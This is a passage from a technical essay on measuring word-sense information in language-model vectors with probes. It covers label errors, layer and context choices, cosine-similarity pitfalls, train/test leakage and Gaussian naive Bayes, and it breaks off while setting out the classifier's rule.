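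If a is a probe's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels, its measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. A perfect probe would score only 96% with these labels, because 4% of them are wrong.

Cevoli and colleagues measured 94% accuracy for "bark" with labels from translations and 98% with human labels. Errors in about 4% of the translation labels could explain the whole difference, but they do not report the actual error rate. They also trained the classifier on the translation labels, but random errors on this scale have little effect on training. If the two senses are equally common, flipping 4% of the labels moves each sense's average vector 4% of the way towards the other and leaves the midpoint between them unchanged.

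With 14 senses, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label by chance, so measured accuracy is roughly a(1 − e), where a is the accuracy against correct labels and e is the share of labels that are wrong. About 12% of the translations for "shade" would have to be wrong to lower measured accuracy from 84% to 74%. This estimate is rough because the second test left out 35 passages.

Systematic labeling errors can instead raise the measured accuracy. Suppose translation software translated "a shade" as "un po'" ("a little") whenever an adjective followed. It would mislabel "They wanted a shade warm enough for the kitchen", which is about paint. A probe that relied on the same grammatical pattern would make the same mistake and be scored as correct. If the probe is wrong on 12 of 200 occurrences, its true accuracy is 94%. If the labels share eight of those errors and are otherwise correct, the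 measured accuracy is 98%.

If 4% of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy can be up to four points too low or too high, depending on which occurrences are mislabeled. A measured accuracy of 94% could therefore correspond to a true accuracy anywhere from 90% to 98%.

Translations could realistically contain errors of this kind. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) presents evidence that translation models choose senses partly from superficial associations between words, and make mistakes when a sentence breaks the usual pattern. If the translation software and the model under study learned similar associations from similar text, the test is partly circular. Accuracy rose when Cevoli and colleagues repeated their test with the raters' labels, so shared errors probably did not account for much of the original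 score.

Human labels can also contain systematic errors. Philippov and colleagues rescored several systems after the lexicographers had corrected 211 labels in the test set. ConSeC, an older system trained on SemCor, gained 113 correct answers and lost 79. Those 79 answers had been scored as correct because they matched labels that the lexicographers later rejected. GPT-5.5 gained 190 and lost only five, but this comparison favours it, since its disagreements with the labels had determined which ones the lexicographers reviewed. Claude Fable 5, which was not used in that selection, gained 177 and lost 17.

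SemCor's errors seem to be biased towards the sense that WordNet lists first. GPT-5.5 chose that sense for 68% of occurrences, compared with 74% in the original labels. After retraining on the new labels, the older systems improved by 12 to 18 points on test items with any other sense and lost up to about three points on items with the first sense. A probe trained on the original labels could learn the same bias, which would raise its accuracy on a test set that shared it.

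### Leaving out disputed occurrences

Researchers often drop occurrences on which their raters disagree. When Cevoli and colleagues did this, they lost one passage for "bark" and 35 of the 500 for "shade".

The 84% accuracy for "shade" therefore applies to the 465 passages that remained, of which the classifier would label about 391 correctly. Its accuracy on all 500 passages would be 78% if it got all 35 excluded passages wrong and 85% if it got them all right. The true figure is probably nearer 78%, since passages that confuse people are likely to be difficult for a classifier too.

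Researchers are justified in leaving out an occurrence that has no correct answer in the sense inventory. The text may be damaged, the right sense may be missing from the inventory, or the writer may have left the meaning open. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about ordinary text should keep occurrences that are only difficult. The rule for leaving out occurrences should depend only on the raters' answers, and researchers should fix it before they see how the probe performs.

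When Philippov and colleagues revised their test set, they removed an occurrence if at least two lexicographers said they could not answer or if all three chose different senses. They removed 56 of the 363 hard cases and published the individual answers. One removed case was "fundamental insights", where the lexicographers could not settle between "basic" and "far-reaching". All three agreed once those two senses were merged, so a researcher using the coarser inventory could have kept the example.

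The 35 passages left out for "shade" include those without a majority and any that most raters labelled "other". The article does not give separate numbers for the two groups. If most were "other", the list of senses was incomplete and leaving them out was reasonable. If most had no majority, they were the kind of passage in which closely related senses are hard to tell apart, and a claim about distinguishing such senses should give the possible 78% alongside the 84%.

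## Choosing the vector that stands for each occurrence

Once the occurrences of "bark" are labeled, a researcher still has to choose which vector to give the probe for each one. A model with 24 layers has at least 24 candidates, and each depends on how much surrounding text the model processed. Cevoli and colleagues used the last layer of the larger BERT, with about 100 words of context. Other reasonable choices could have raised or lowered their accuracy, even with the same occurrences and labels.

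### Which model

Researchers can save internal vectors only from models they can run themselves, so work on word senses relies on open models. Recent studies have used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and their findings may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

Larger models tend to separate senses better, up to a point. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested Pythia, a family of left-to-right models trained on the same text. They measured the distance between a model's two vectors for a noun in sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and calculated how much of the variation in people's relatedness ratings these distances explained. The distances explained 15% of the variation for the smallest model (14 million parameters), 52% for one with 410 million and 60% for one with 6.9 billion. The benchmark for human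 raters was 64%.

The direction of attention can matter more than model size. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared 21 models on 100 English and 100 Chinese homonyms. DeBERTa-v3-large, which uses context on both sides of a word, separated the English homonyms best and did better than left-to-right models about 16 times its size. Some of that advantage may come from the input, because a left-to-right model is at a disadvantage when the cue follows the homonym.

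### When the cue comes after the word

Scott and colleagues gave three left-to-right models the sentence "The bank of the river was muddy". As in "The bark was covered in moss", the cue comes after the ambiguous word, so the vector at "bank" depends only on "The bank". This sentence is a counterexample to their claim that the vector of each ambiguous word has already integrated the relevant context. In another of their sentences, "The tree bark feels rough", the cue "tree" comes before "bark", so the vector can reflect it.

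Accuracy is limited when the cues to a word's sense come after the word. Suppose a word has two equally common senses, and in 30 of 100 test sentences nothing before the word indicates which is meant. A model that used every available cue perfectly, with a perfect probe, would get the other 70 right and about 15 of the 30 by guessing, for an accuracy of about 85%. The 15 points lost would come from the position of the cues, not from a weakness in how the model represents senses.

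The simplest remedy is to use only sentences in which the cue comes first. Rivière and Trott kept 504 of the 672 sentence pairs in their dataset, dropping those with ambiguous verbs, whose cue comes afterwards, as in "broke the promise".

A second remedy is to take the vector at a later word. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, tested whether later positions hold information about earlier words. They trained probes on five-word sentences with a subject, a verb and an object to predict from each word's last-layer vector whether the subject or the object was animate. In a small version of Llama, a left-to-right model, a probe on the sentence's last word predicted the subject's animacy with 94% accuracy.

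Animacy is mostly a fixed property of a noun, so this result does not show that a word's sense in context is equally easy to recover from later positions. A probe that received the vector at "river" could predict the riverbank sense from the identity of "river" alone, even if the model had never connected the two words. Using a more neutral position, such as the full stop, reduces this problem. But the vector there may reflect the whole sentence, so a high score would be weaker evidence about "bank" in particular.

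Repeating the sentence avoids this difficulty. In "The bank of the river was muddy. The bank of the river was muddy", the vector at the second "bank" can include information from the first "river". Springer and colleagues proposed this method under the name "echo embeddings". Feng and colleagues describe it but did not measure its effect on word senses. Repeated sentences are unusual input, so a researcher would need to check that the repetition does not change the vectors in other ways.

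The most drastic remedy is to enable two-way attention in a left-to-right model and train it further to predict hidden words. Feng and colleagues compared the small Llama before and after this change. They also tested a version that also had contrastive training, which teaches a model to give similar vectors to matching texts and dissimilar vectors to texts that don't match.

| Model | Object's animacy, from the first word | Subject's animacy, from the last word |
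|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 94% | 94% |
| Llama, left-to-right | 54% | 94% |
| Llama, two-way attention | 85% | 77% |
| Llama, two-way attention and supervised contrastive training | 99% | 99% |

Two-way attention gave the model access to later words but weakened its use of earlier ones, which the contrastive training then restored. The pattern was less clear in a task closer to word senses, in which a probe classified whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Using only the cosine similarity of the two vectors, the probe was right 58% of the time for the original Llama, 52% with two-way attention, 65% after supervised contrastive training, and 68% for the larger BERT. There were only 280 test pairs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. A retrained model's score is also not evidence about the original model.

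Attention direction made little difference when Feng and colleagues predicted human ratings of how concrete a word is in context. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82 for both BERT base and the unmodified Llama. The correlations were still above 0.7 when the models processed the word alone, so much of this information comes from the word itself.

### Which layer

In 2022 the usual practice was to add up a model's last four layers. Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados tested this practice in *LMMS Reloaded* (2022) by scoring every layer of 14 BERT-era models. They used the nearest-centroid method that Peters and colleagues had applied to ELMo, again with centroids from SemCor, and found that the last layer was not the best in any of the models.

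In one large version of BERT, vectors from before the first layer, which contain almost no information about context, scored 53. The score rose to 75 in the second-to-last layer and fell to 72 in the last. XLNet, a model of similar size, peaked at 73 in layer 8 of 24 and fell to 68 in the last layer. If the BERT figures are a guide, Cevoli and colleagues may have lost a little accuracy by using the last layer.

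The loss can be much greater in other models. Teglia and colleagues used the same method on five models with 12 layers each. On SemCor, DeBERTa-v3 scored 71 in layers 7 and 8 but only 55 in layer 12. Comparing the models by their last layers would rank it lowest of the five, although it scored highest when each model was measured at its best layer. BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to predict hidden words, peaked in layers 10 and 11. DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, which learn to detect replaced words, peaked earlier.

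Ma and colleagues extended the comparison to newer left-to-right models. GPT-4o wrote ten English sentences for each sense of a homonym, and linguists checked them. For each layer, the researchers measured how much smaller the angle was between vectors that shared a sense than between vectors that didn't, after adjusting for the similarity of randomly chosen words. A higher score, in degrees, means better separation.

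| Model | Context available | Best layer, English | Score, English | Best layer, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | both sides | 7 of 12 | 18.5 | not tested |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | both sides | 12 of 24 | 25.3 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | left only | 48 of 48 | 15.8 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | left only | 6 of 32 | 16.9 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | left only | 8 of 28 | 14.0 | 10 |

The depth at which transformers separate senses best varies with the language and the model. The best layer for Llama-3.1-8B was near the bottom for English and three quarters of the way up for Chinese. The best layer can also vary between models in the same family. Rivière and Trott found the closest match to human ratings at layer 3 in the smallest Pythia model but at layer 24, the last, in the 410-million-parameter model.

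The layer that separates senses best also depends on the measure. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, Scott and colleagues found the greatest distance between senses in the middle layers, while Ma and colleagues found the best separation at layer 9. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), which uses another measure based on cosine similarity, reports the best separation in the last layer. For BERT base, Ma and colleagues found the best separation at layer 7, but Teglia and colleagues found it at layer 10 or 11, depending on the dictionary.

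A common explanation for the decline in the last layers is that they specialise in the task the model was trained on. At "bark" in "The tree bark feels rough", a left-to-right model has to predict "feels", and the sense of "bark" is useful only as far as it affects that prediction. A classifier can therefore score low on the last layer even if earlier layers clearly distinguish the senses. Accuracy changes across layers in different ways for other properties. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that in BERT base, a word's base form was easiest to decode at the input, with an accuracy of 0.91, and hardest in the last layer, at 0.63.

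A researcher can also combine layers. *LMMS Reloaded* proposes a weighted sum in which layer l, with score s_l on a separate labelled set, has the weight

w_l = exp(s_l / t) / Σ_k exp(s_k / t).

The constant t controls how strongly the sum favours the best layers. At the recommended value of 0.005, a layer that scores one percentage point higher than another gets about seven times its weight. On a standard test set, replacing the sum of the last four layers with this weighted sum raised the larger XLNet's score from 66 to 74 but barely changed a large BERT's. A probe trained on such a sum can show that the senses are decodable from the layers together, but not where in the model they are.

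Reports on single-layer probes are most informative when they give the score at every layer. If researchers also want one headline figure, they should choose the layer without using the test set.

### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Most of these layer profiles are based on cosine similarity or angles between vectors, and a trained classifier may produce a different profile. Scott and colleagues found that the typical cosine distance between two senses of a homonym in Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42 in the late ones. We can't tell from these distances alone whether the sense becomes harder to decode in the late layers.

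Transformer vectors often point in similar directions even when the words are unrelated. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) attributed this to a few "rogue dimensions" with values so large that they dominate cosine similarity. Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors dimension by dimension, adds the products and divides by the vectors' lengths. A dimension with values around 30 in both vectors contributes about 900 to the sum, while one with values around 0.5 contributes about 0.25.

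Suppose every vector for "bark" has the value 30 in one dimension, and all its other dimensions together contribute 300 to its squared length. The total is 1,200. If c is the cosine similarity of two vectors in the other dimensions, their overall similarity is

(900 + 300c) / 1,200 = 0.75 + 0.25c.

If c averages 0.4 for pairs with the same sense and 0 for pairs with different senses, the overall similarities are 0.85 and 0.75. One dimension that carries no information about the sense reduces the gap from 0.4 to 0.1.

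The effect is worse if the large dimension varies between occurrences. It might be 30 in some sentences and −30 in others, for reasons unrelated to meaning. Two vectors for the same sense but with opposite signs in that dimension would then have a similarity of −0.65, while two for different senses with the same sign would have a similarity of 0.75. Cosine similarity would therefore group the sentences by the sign of that dimension instead of by sense.

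A trained classifier can avoid this problem because it learns from the labels which dimensions help. A linear classifier can give the large dimension a weight close to zero and separate the senses using the rest. For example, the study of "bark" found a small gap in cosine similarity but high accuracy. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that supervised contrastive training made Llama's vectors for unrelated words more alike, yet probes on that model generally did better than probes on the others.

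Researchers who need cosine similarity can reduce the distortion by subtracting the average vector from every vector, as Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did in *From Associations to Activations* before comparing words in eight left-to-right models. This removes a large value that all the vectors share, but it does not help with a dimension that swings between 30 and −30. In that case, researchers can divide each dimension by its standard deviation.

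The same caution applies to DeBERTa-v3's drop in its last layer. On SemCor, the average similarity in that layer was 0.82 within senses and 0.79 between them, compared with 0.58 and 0.46 in layer 8. Teglia and colleagues chose senses by cosine similarity, so a trained probe might recover some of the 16 points that the last layer seemed to lose. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their distances do not show whether a linear classifier could separate the senses, and they leave probing each layer to future work.

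Some evidence suggests that trained probes produce flatter profiles, though it concerns grammar. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that accuracy in predicting a word's inflection stayed between 0.92 and 0.98 at all five depths tested in Llama-3-8B, but fell from 0.96 to 0.84 over the last quarter of the layers in the smallest GPT-2.

### Words that the tokenizer splits

A common word like "bark" is usually a single token, but a tokenizer may split a rarer one such as "labyrinthus" into several pieces, each with its own vector. Researchers usually average these vectors. Teglia, Ma, Feng, Schiekiera and their colleagues all did this, as did Rivière and Trott. Averaging gives every occurrence one vector of the same length, but researchers seem to do it more by convention than because they have compared it with alternatives.

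In a two-way model, the vector for every piece can depend on the whole word and its context, but in a left-to-right model, the vector for the first piece depends only on that piece and the text before it. If "labyrinthus" and "laboratory" both started with the piece "lab", that piece would have the same vector in either word when the preceding text was the same. Averaging mixes that vector with later ones that depend on more of the word. The vector for the last piece can depend on the whole word, so it is a natural alternative to the average in left-to-right models. A researcher can easily run the probe both ways and report both scores.

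Scott and colleagues largely avoided the problem of split words by looking for words that were single tokens in the models they tested. That works for a handful of common nouns but would exclude much of a dictionary. Even short words need checking, since some tokenizers, including RoBERTa's, treat a word differently depending on whether a space comes before it. The word "bark" may therefore have a different token at the start of a passage than in the middle.

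### How much surrounding text

Longer texts usually contain more cues to a word's sense. The passages of about 100 words in the "bark" study might mention a dog or a tree several times, while a single sentence might not mention either. If a probe does poorly with short sentences, the text may not make the senses clear.

*Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2024) compared short and long contexts in BERT base. In the short sentences, the ambiguous word was always the second word, as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief". Linear probes decoded the senses in these sentences best from the middle and upper layers. For longer sentences from news and Wikipedia, accuracy was about the same in every layer. The researchers concluded that differences between layers found with short, uniform sentences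 may not apply to ordinary text.

That warning is sensible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because the two sets also differed in genre, in the position of the word and in how evenly the senses were distributed. The probes did very poorly on a third set, which had only one sentence for each sense. That result is weak evidence about BERT, because a sense with one sentence cannot appear in both the training and the test data.

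A better test would use the same occurrences but vary the amount of text around each "bark", such as 10, 30 and 100 words, and train and test a new probe at each length. In a left-to-right model, only the context before "bark" can affect its vector. If "bark" is near the middle of a 100-word passage, that context is about 50 words long, so a fair comparison with BERT would match the amount of context available to each model rather than the length of the passage.

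## Dividing occurrences into training and test sets

A probe's accuracy also depends on how closely the test occurrences resemble the training ones. The simplest method, a random split, assigns each occurrence to training or test by chance, as Cevoli and colleagues did with "bark" and "shade". The alternative, a grouped split, keeps related occurrences, such as all those from one document, in the same set. Switching between the two can change accuracy by ten points or more, even with the same labels and type of classifier.

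### What each split tests

| How the researcher divides the occurrences | What is new in the test set | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| At random | The particular contexts | The probe works on more contexts like those in training |
| By document | The texts | It works on new texts of the same kind |
| By collocation | The neighbouring words that often give the sense away | It does not depend on familiar phrases |
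| By genre | The kind of writing | It works on unfamiliar kinds of use |
| By word | The ambiguous words themselves | Vectors for different words represent a category in a similar way |

A collocation is a combination of the ambiguous word with a particular neighbour, such as "tree bark". In *One Sense per Collocation* (1993), Yarowsky found that a word with two senses nearly always keeps the same one within a collocation. The rule held with 90% to 99% accuracy, depending on how he defined senses and collocations. A probe trained on twenty examples of "tree bark" can therefore classify another one correctly if the vector contains even a little information about the word "tree". If every occurrence of "tree bark" is in the training set, the test set shows whether the probe can also classify "bark" in sentences such as "The bark was peeling off the old oak".

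*One Sense per Collocation and Genre/Topic Variations* (Martinez and Agirre, 2000) compared three ways of dividing the data. It used occurrences of 21 nouns and verbs, labelled with WordNet senses, from the Wall Street Journal and the Brown Corpus, which covers many kinds of American prose. The classifier used neighbouring words and grammatical categories instead of model vectors.

| Test text | Random split | Split by file or directory | Trained on the other collection |
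|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 65.2% | 64.4% | 48.9% |
| Brown Corpus | 57.2% | 51.4% | 44.8% |

Keeping files together lowered the score by almost six points on the Brown Corpus but by less than one on the Wall Street Journal. Martinez and Agirre suggest that this is because Brown's files differ more in topic and genre. The Wall Street Journal articles are mostly business news.

Changing the collection reduced accuracy much more, and genre seems to be a large part of the reason. On Brown's newspaper reports, rules based on neighbouring content words were right 62.5% of the time when learned from the Wall Street Journal and 54.1% when learned from the rest of Brown. Differences in labelling also caused some of the loss. Annotators gave "point of view" one sense in 13 of 15 Brown examples and a different one in all 19 from the Wall Street Journal. A probe tested on a new genre can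 lose accuracy in the same way if different people labelled the two sets.

### One sense per discourse

Leakage is overlap between training and test data that makes the test score a misleading measure of performance on new data. Word-sense data are especially prone to it because a word tends to keep one sense throughout a document.

In *One Sense Per Discourse*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) tested this tendency with nine ambiguous words, including "antenna" and "drum". Five judges saw pairs of lines from an encyclopedia and decided whether the word had the same sense in both. Of the 54 pairs from the same article, 51 (94%) shared a sense. The paper's better-known figure of 98% assumes that 60% of words are unambiguous and so always keep their sense, which makes 94% the relevant figure for a probe of ambiguous words. One of the researchers also checked the Brown Corpus and found the same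 sense in 102 of 106 pairs.

The tendency is weaker for fine distinctions. Hauer and Kondrak (2019), in *One Homonym per Translation*, cite a 1998 study by Krovetz in which only 67% of the ambiguous words in SemCor followed the rule. They then tested a version limited to homonyms and found that 99.6% of 2,126 combinations of a word and a SemCor document contained only one of the word's unrelated meanings. That figure is somewhat inflated, because a word that occurs only once in a document counts in favour of the rule. The three percentages also measure different things (pairs, words, and combinations of word and document), so they are only roughly comparable.

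For a homonym like "bark", then, one labelled occurrence usually reveals the sense of every other occurrence in the document. If some of these occurrences are in the training set, a probe can do well on the rest by detecting the document's subject, its characters' names or its author's style. Those cues would help less with "shade", since a novelist can mention the shade of a tree and a shade of blue in one chapter. A random split may therefore exaggerate the difference in accuracy between a homonym and a polyseme.

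Even a few occurrences per document are enough to cause a problem. If a sample contains n occurrences from one document and the researcher puts half the sample in each set at random, the chance that a given test occurrence has at least one companion in training is about

1 − (1/2)^(n−1).

This is 50% for two occurrences, 75% for three and 94% for five.

Labelling can add to the effect. Gale and colleagues used the rule to save work, by choosing documents with many occurrences of a word and labelling them all at once. Any occurrence that breaks the rule then gets the wrong label, and a probe that has learned only the document's topic is scored as correct when it repeats the mistake.

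### Overlapping passages

Occurrences that are close together can also share much of their context. If "bark" appears twice, 30 words apart, then 100-word passages centred on each occurrence have 70 words in common. Because Cevoli and colleagues used whole sentences, two occurrences of "bark" in the same sentence would have had different vectors computed from identical passages.

Splitting by document removes this overlap. If all the occurrences come from one long text, such as a novel, the researcher can instead train on some continuous stretches, test on others and discard occurrences near the boundaries. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for predicting brain activity from language-model vectors, includes this option. In its tests, shuffling neighbouring moments of a story between training and test data gave substantially higher scores than using continuous blocks, and trimming the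 block boundaries lowered the scores further.

Overlap sometimes matters less. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes probes that predict a numerical property at each position in a long sequence, where neighbouring positions have similar values. Their median R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.986 with a random split, 0.970 with continuous blocks and 0.976 on separate sequences.

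### How much leakage can raise a score

Here is an invented example. A researcher tests a probe for "bark" with a random split and finds that 60% of the test occurrences come from documents that are also in the training set. The probe gets 98% of those right and 88% of the others. The reported accuracy is

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 88% = 94%.

The best estimate of accuracy on a new document is 88%, which means twice the reported error rate. But documents in which "bark" occurs once may differ from those in which it occurs often, so the researcher should also train and test again with a split by document.

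*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) gives this kind of breakdown for short descriptions of goods bought by US state governments. With a random split, about 61% of the test descriptions also appeared in the full training data, because offices keep buying the same things. On California's records, a word-based naive Bayes classifier assigned the right product code to 56.0% of the descriptions it had seen in training and 31.9% of the new ones. In a commercial product, human reviewers accepted 32.4% of the suggestions for new descriptions, so the lower figure seems to be the realistic one.

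Leakage can also hide differences between methods. On one of Gupta's two datasets, scores from a random split did not distinguish a fine-tuned transformer from a simple method that copied the code of the most similar description. With each of the three other splits, the transformer was 2.3 to 3.6 points ahead.

Documents can have a similar effect. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, split a dataset about protein interactions both randomly and by document. F1 was more than ten points lower with the document split for all three systems they tried, including a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, which fell from 77.9 to 64.4. To measure the overlap between training and test sets, they found the training item with the most similar word counts to each test item, then averaged these similarities. The average was 97 out of 100 for the random split and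 67 for the document split. A researcher could run the same check on passages containing "bark" before training any probe.

In other cases, grouping changes almost nothing. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports on probes that detect errors in a model's reasoning, using data with several variants of each problem. Keeping all variants of a problem in the same set changed the scores for five models by at most 0.003, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *PRISM* (2026) describes an audit of the data for a probe that detects whether a model has noticed it is being tested. The released code put 194 of the 685 positive test examples in the training set as well, and it split the two versions of many prompts between the training and test sets. But a classifier that used only the words scored 96.5% with these leaks and 96.0% without them. The audit did not retrain the original probe on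 clean data, so the probe's accuracy could still have been inflated.

These results can't be used to correct a published score, because the size of the effect depends on how much the items in a group resemble each other and how hard the task is for new groups. Homonyms may be easy enough to tell apart that accuracy stays high on new documents. Hauer and Kondrak trained a classifier based on surrounding words on SemCor and tested it on other datasets. It chose the right homonym in 506 of 522 cases, though some of that success may come from one meaning being much more common than the other.

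### Paired sentences with opposite labels

Leakage can also lower a score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained linear probes to detect whether a text given to a model contradicted what the model had learned. Each question came in two versions, one with a contradiction and one without. When Yen split the examples at random, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It rose to 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each question in the same set.

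The two versions of a question are nearly identical but have opposite labels. If one is in the training set, the probe learns to give its label to vectors in that region. The other version then turns up in the test set with a very similar vector, and the probe gives it the wrong label. In the extreme case, a random split with 80% of the examples in training would leave about 80% of the test examples with a partner there. A probe that copied the partner's label whenever it could and guessed otherwise would score

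0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 10%.

"She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", a pair from the materials used by Rivière and Trott, differ by one word, but "lamb" has a different sense label in each. In an early layer, where context has had little effect, the two vectors for "lamb" may be almost the same. A random split that separates such pairs could push accuracy below chance in that layer and make the improvement in later layers look larger than it is. Researchers who use such pairs should always keep both sentences together, in either the training set or the test set.

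### Testing on words the probe has not seen

A probe trained on "bark" learns a boundary between two groups of vectors for that word. Its labels, dog sound and tree covering, do not apply to "shade" or "bank", so the probe cannot be tested on those words. Even a perfect score on "bark" would not show whether the model represents senses in a general way or just happens to separate these two.

To test for something more general, a researcher needs labels that many words share. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, used 34 broad classes such as food, organisation and location. "Apple" belongs to organisation in "Apple stock rises" and to food in "Apple juice is healthy". They trained probes on BERT vectors for 35,399 words and tested the probes on 44,250 other words. BERT reached an F1 of almost 85%, and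 its best layer scored up to 16 points higher than an average of BERT's input vectors for the words in the sentence.

This is good evidence that BERT represents broad classes in a similar way across words. It is weaker evidence about ambiguity, because the class often follows from the word alone. Averaging all of a word's BERT vectors into one, which removes the differences between contexts, also worked very well for predicting which classes the word could belong to.

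A split by phrase comes closer to testing a distinction that depends on context. In *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) trained a probe to tell idiomatic uses of phrases like "hit the road" from literal ones, using the average of BERT's last-layer vectors for each sentence. They trained it on 21 expressions and tested it on seven others whose verbs did not appear in the training expressions. The probe ranked an idiomatic sentence above a literal one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random vectors. When they chose the seven test expressions at random, so that verbs could overlap, the figure was 85%. The probe must have learned something that different idioms share, but this could come from the surrounding words, because each average covered the whole sentence.

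If a probe is tested on many words that also appeared in its training set, it can memorise a label for each word. Once it has learned that "dog" is a noun, it only has to recognise "dog" again. Rosa and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, measured this effect with parts of speech in a transformer that translates Czech into English. They divided the training sentences into two halves and trained the probe on one. They then compared its accuracy on test words that appeared only in that half ("seen") with its accuracy on those that appeared only in the other ("unseen"). Unlike a control task, which gives each word a random label, this method uses the real labels.

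| Vectors | Probe | Training sentences | Seen words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Linear | 50 | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Contextual | Linear | 30,000 | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| Contextual | Neural network | 50 | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| Contextual | Neural network | 30,000 | 97.7% | 96.1% |
| Static | Linear | 50 | 98.5% | 74.3% |
| Static | Linear | 30,000 | 93.5% | 88.0% |
| Static | Neural network | 50 | 98.5% | 76.6% |
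| Static | Neural network | 30,000 | 98.4% | 94.2% |

Memorisation strongly affected the results for static vectors, with a gap of up to 24 points. The gap never exceeded five points for contextual vectors, and it disappeared for the linear probe with the most training data. The method mostly measures memorisation of less common words, because a frequent word appears in both halves and so counts as neither seen nor unseen.

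Memorising word identities could help a probe that classifies many words as food or organisation, but not one trained and tested only on "bark", because every occurrence is the same word. A probe that had memorised "Apple" as an organisation would classify it correctly in most business news but incorrectly in recipes. Researchers who combine many words should therefore report accuracy on unseen words separately, or put all occurrences of each word in either the training set or the test set, as Zhao and colleagues did.

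### Rare senses and repeated splits

A random split can put every occurrence of a rare sense on the same side. With equal halves, the chance of this is about (1/2)^(k−1) for a sense with k occurrences, which is 25% for three occurrences and 6% for five. If they are all in the test set, the probe cannot choose that sense and gets every occurrence wrong, and if they are all in the training set, the score doesn't measure performance on that sense. A sense that occurs only once always has one of these problems. Hauer and Kondrak's classifier had trouble with "match" as a piece of wood because SemCor contains that sense only once.

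A stratified split prevents this by dividing each sense in the same proportion. Cevoli and colleagues mention only the size of the halves and the seed, so their split was probably not stratified. This would matter more for the 14 senses of "shade" than for the two of "bark". Stratifying can conflict with grouping. If every example of "shade" meaning a ghost comes from one play, no split by document can put that sense in both the training and test sets. The researcher then has to find more documents or leave the sense out and report a score for the rest.

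The result of any single split also depends partly on chance. In cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into parts, often ten, and tests on each in turn after training on the rest, so every occurrence is tested once. The parts can be groups of documents. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) kept prompts that shared a noun or a pair of names in the same part for most of its probes.

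Another option is to repeat the split with different seeds. Rosa and colleagues did this ten times. For a linear probe on static vectors, the standard deviation of accuracy on unseen words was 7.6 points with 50 training sentences and 1.3 points with 30,000. The accuracy from a single split of a small dataset can therefore be several points off. If the split leaks, though, repeating it only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

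### Choosing layers and settings

Researchers often try every layer of a model and report the best. If they use the test set to choose it, the winning score is too high, because it reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose all 24 layers of a model would give 90% accuracy on an unlimited supply of new occurrences, and the test set has 250. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of about

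√(0.9 × 0.1 / 250) = 1.9 percentage points.

If the layers' errors were independent, the highest of the 24 scores would average nearly 94%. But neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. Trying several classifiers and settings as well would increase the gain.

The usual solution is to make choices on a third set of data, called a validation set. The researcher trains a probe for each layer, picks the layer that does best on the validation set and only then measures accuracy on the test set. Zhao and colleagues kept 8,850 words for this purpose and used them to study how much context BERT needed. When there are too few occurrences for three sets, the researcher can use cross-validation and choose a layer in each round using only the training parts. Gupta avoided the problem by fixing every setting in advance.

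The validation set needs the same grouping as the test set, since leakage can change which layer looks best. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain* (2024) shows this in research that uses GPT-2's vectors to predict brain recordings. Shuffling the data almost reversed the ranking of the layers obtained with continuous blocks of text (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in another). On the shuffled data, GPT-2 did worse than a simple set of features that recorded only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were close together. A researcher who chose a layer for "bark" with a leaky validation set could likewise pick the layer that best identifies the document instead of the one that best separates the senses.

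## How Gaussian naive Bayes decides, and when it misses information

The score depends on the classifier even when the labels, vectors and split stay the same. Cevoli and colleagues trained Gaussian naive Bayes on about 250 examples for each word, each a vector of 1,024 dimensions. This classifier treats each dimension separately, so it can miss a sense that another simple classifier would find in the same vectors.

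### The rule

Let x be the vector for a new occurrence, with values x₁ to x_d in its d dimensions. For each sense s, the classifier multiplies the frequency of the sense by one probability density per dimension:

P(s | x) ∝ P(s) · p(x₁ | s) · p(x₂ | s) · … · p(x_d | s).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the densities is correct only if the dimensions vary independently within each sense, and this is the "naive" assumption in the classifier's name. Each density is a normal curve with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

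p(x_j | s) = exp(−(x_j − μ_sj)² / 2σ²_sj) / √(2πσ²_sj).

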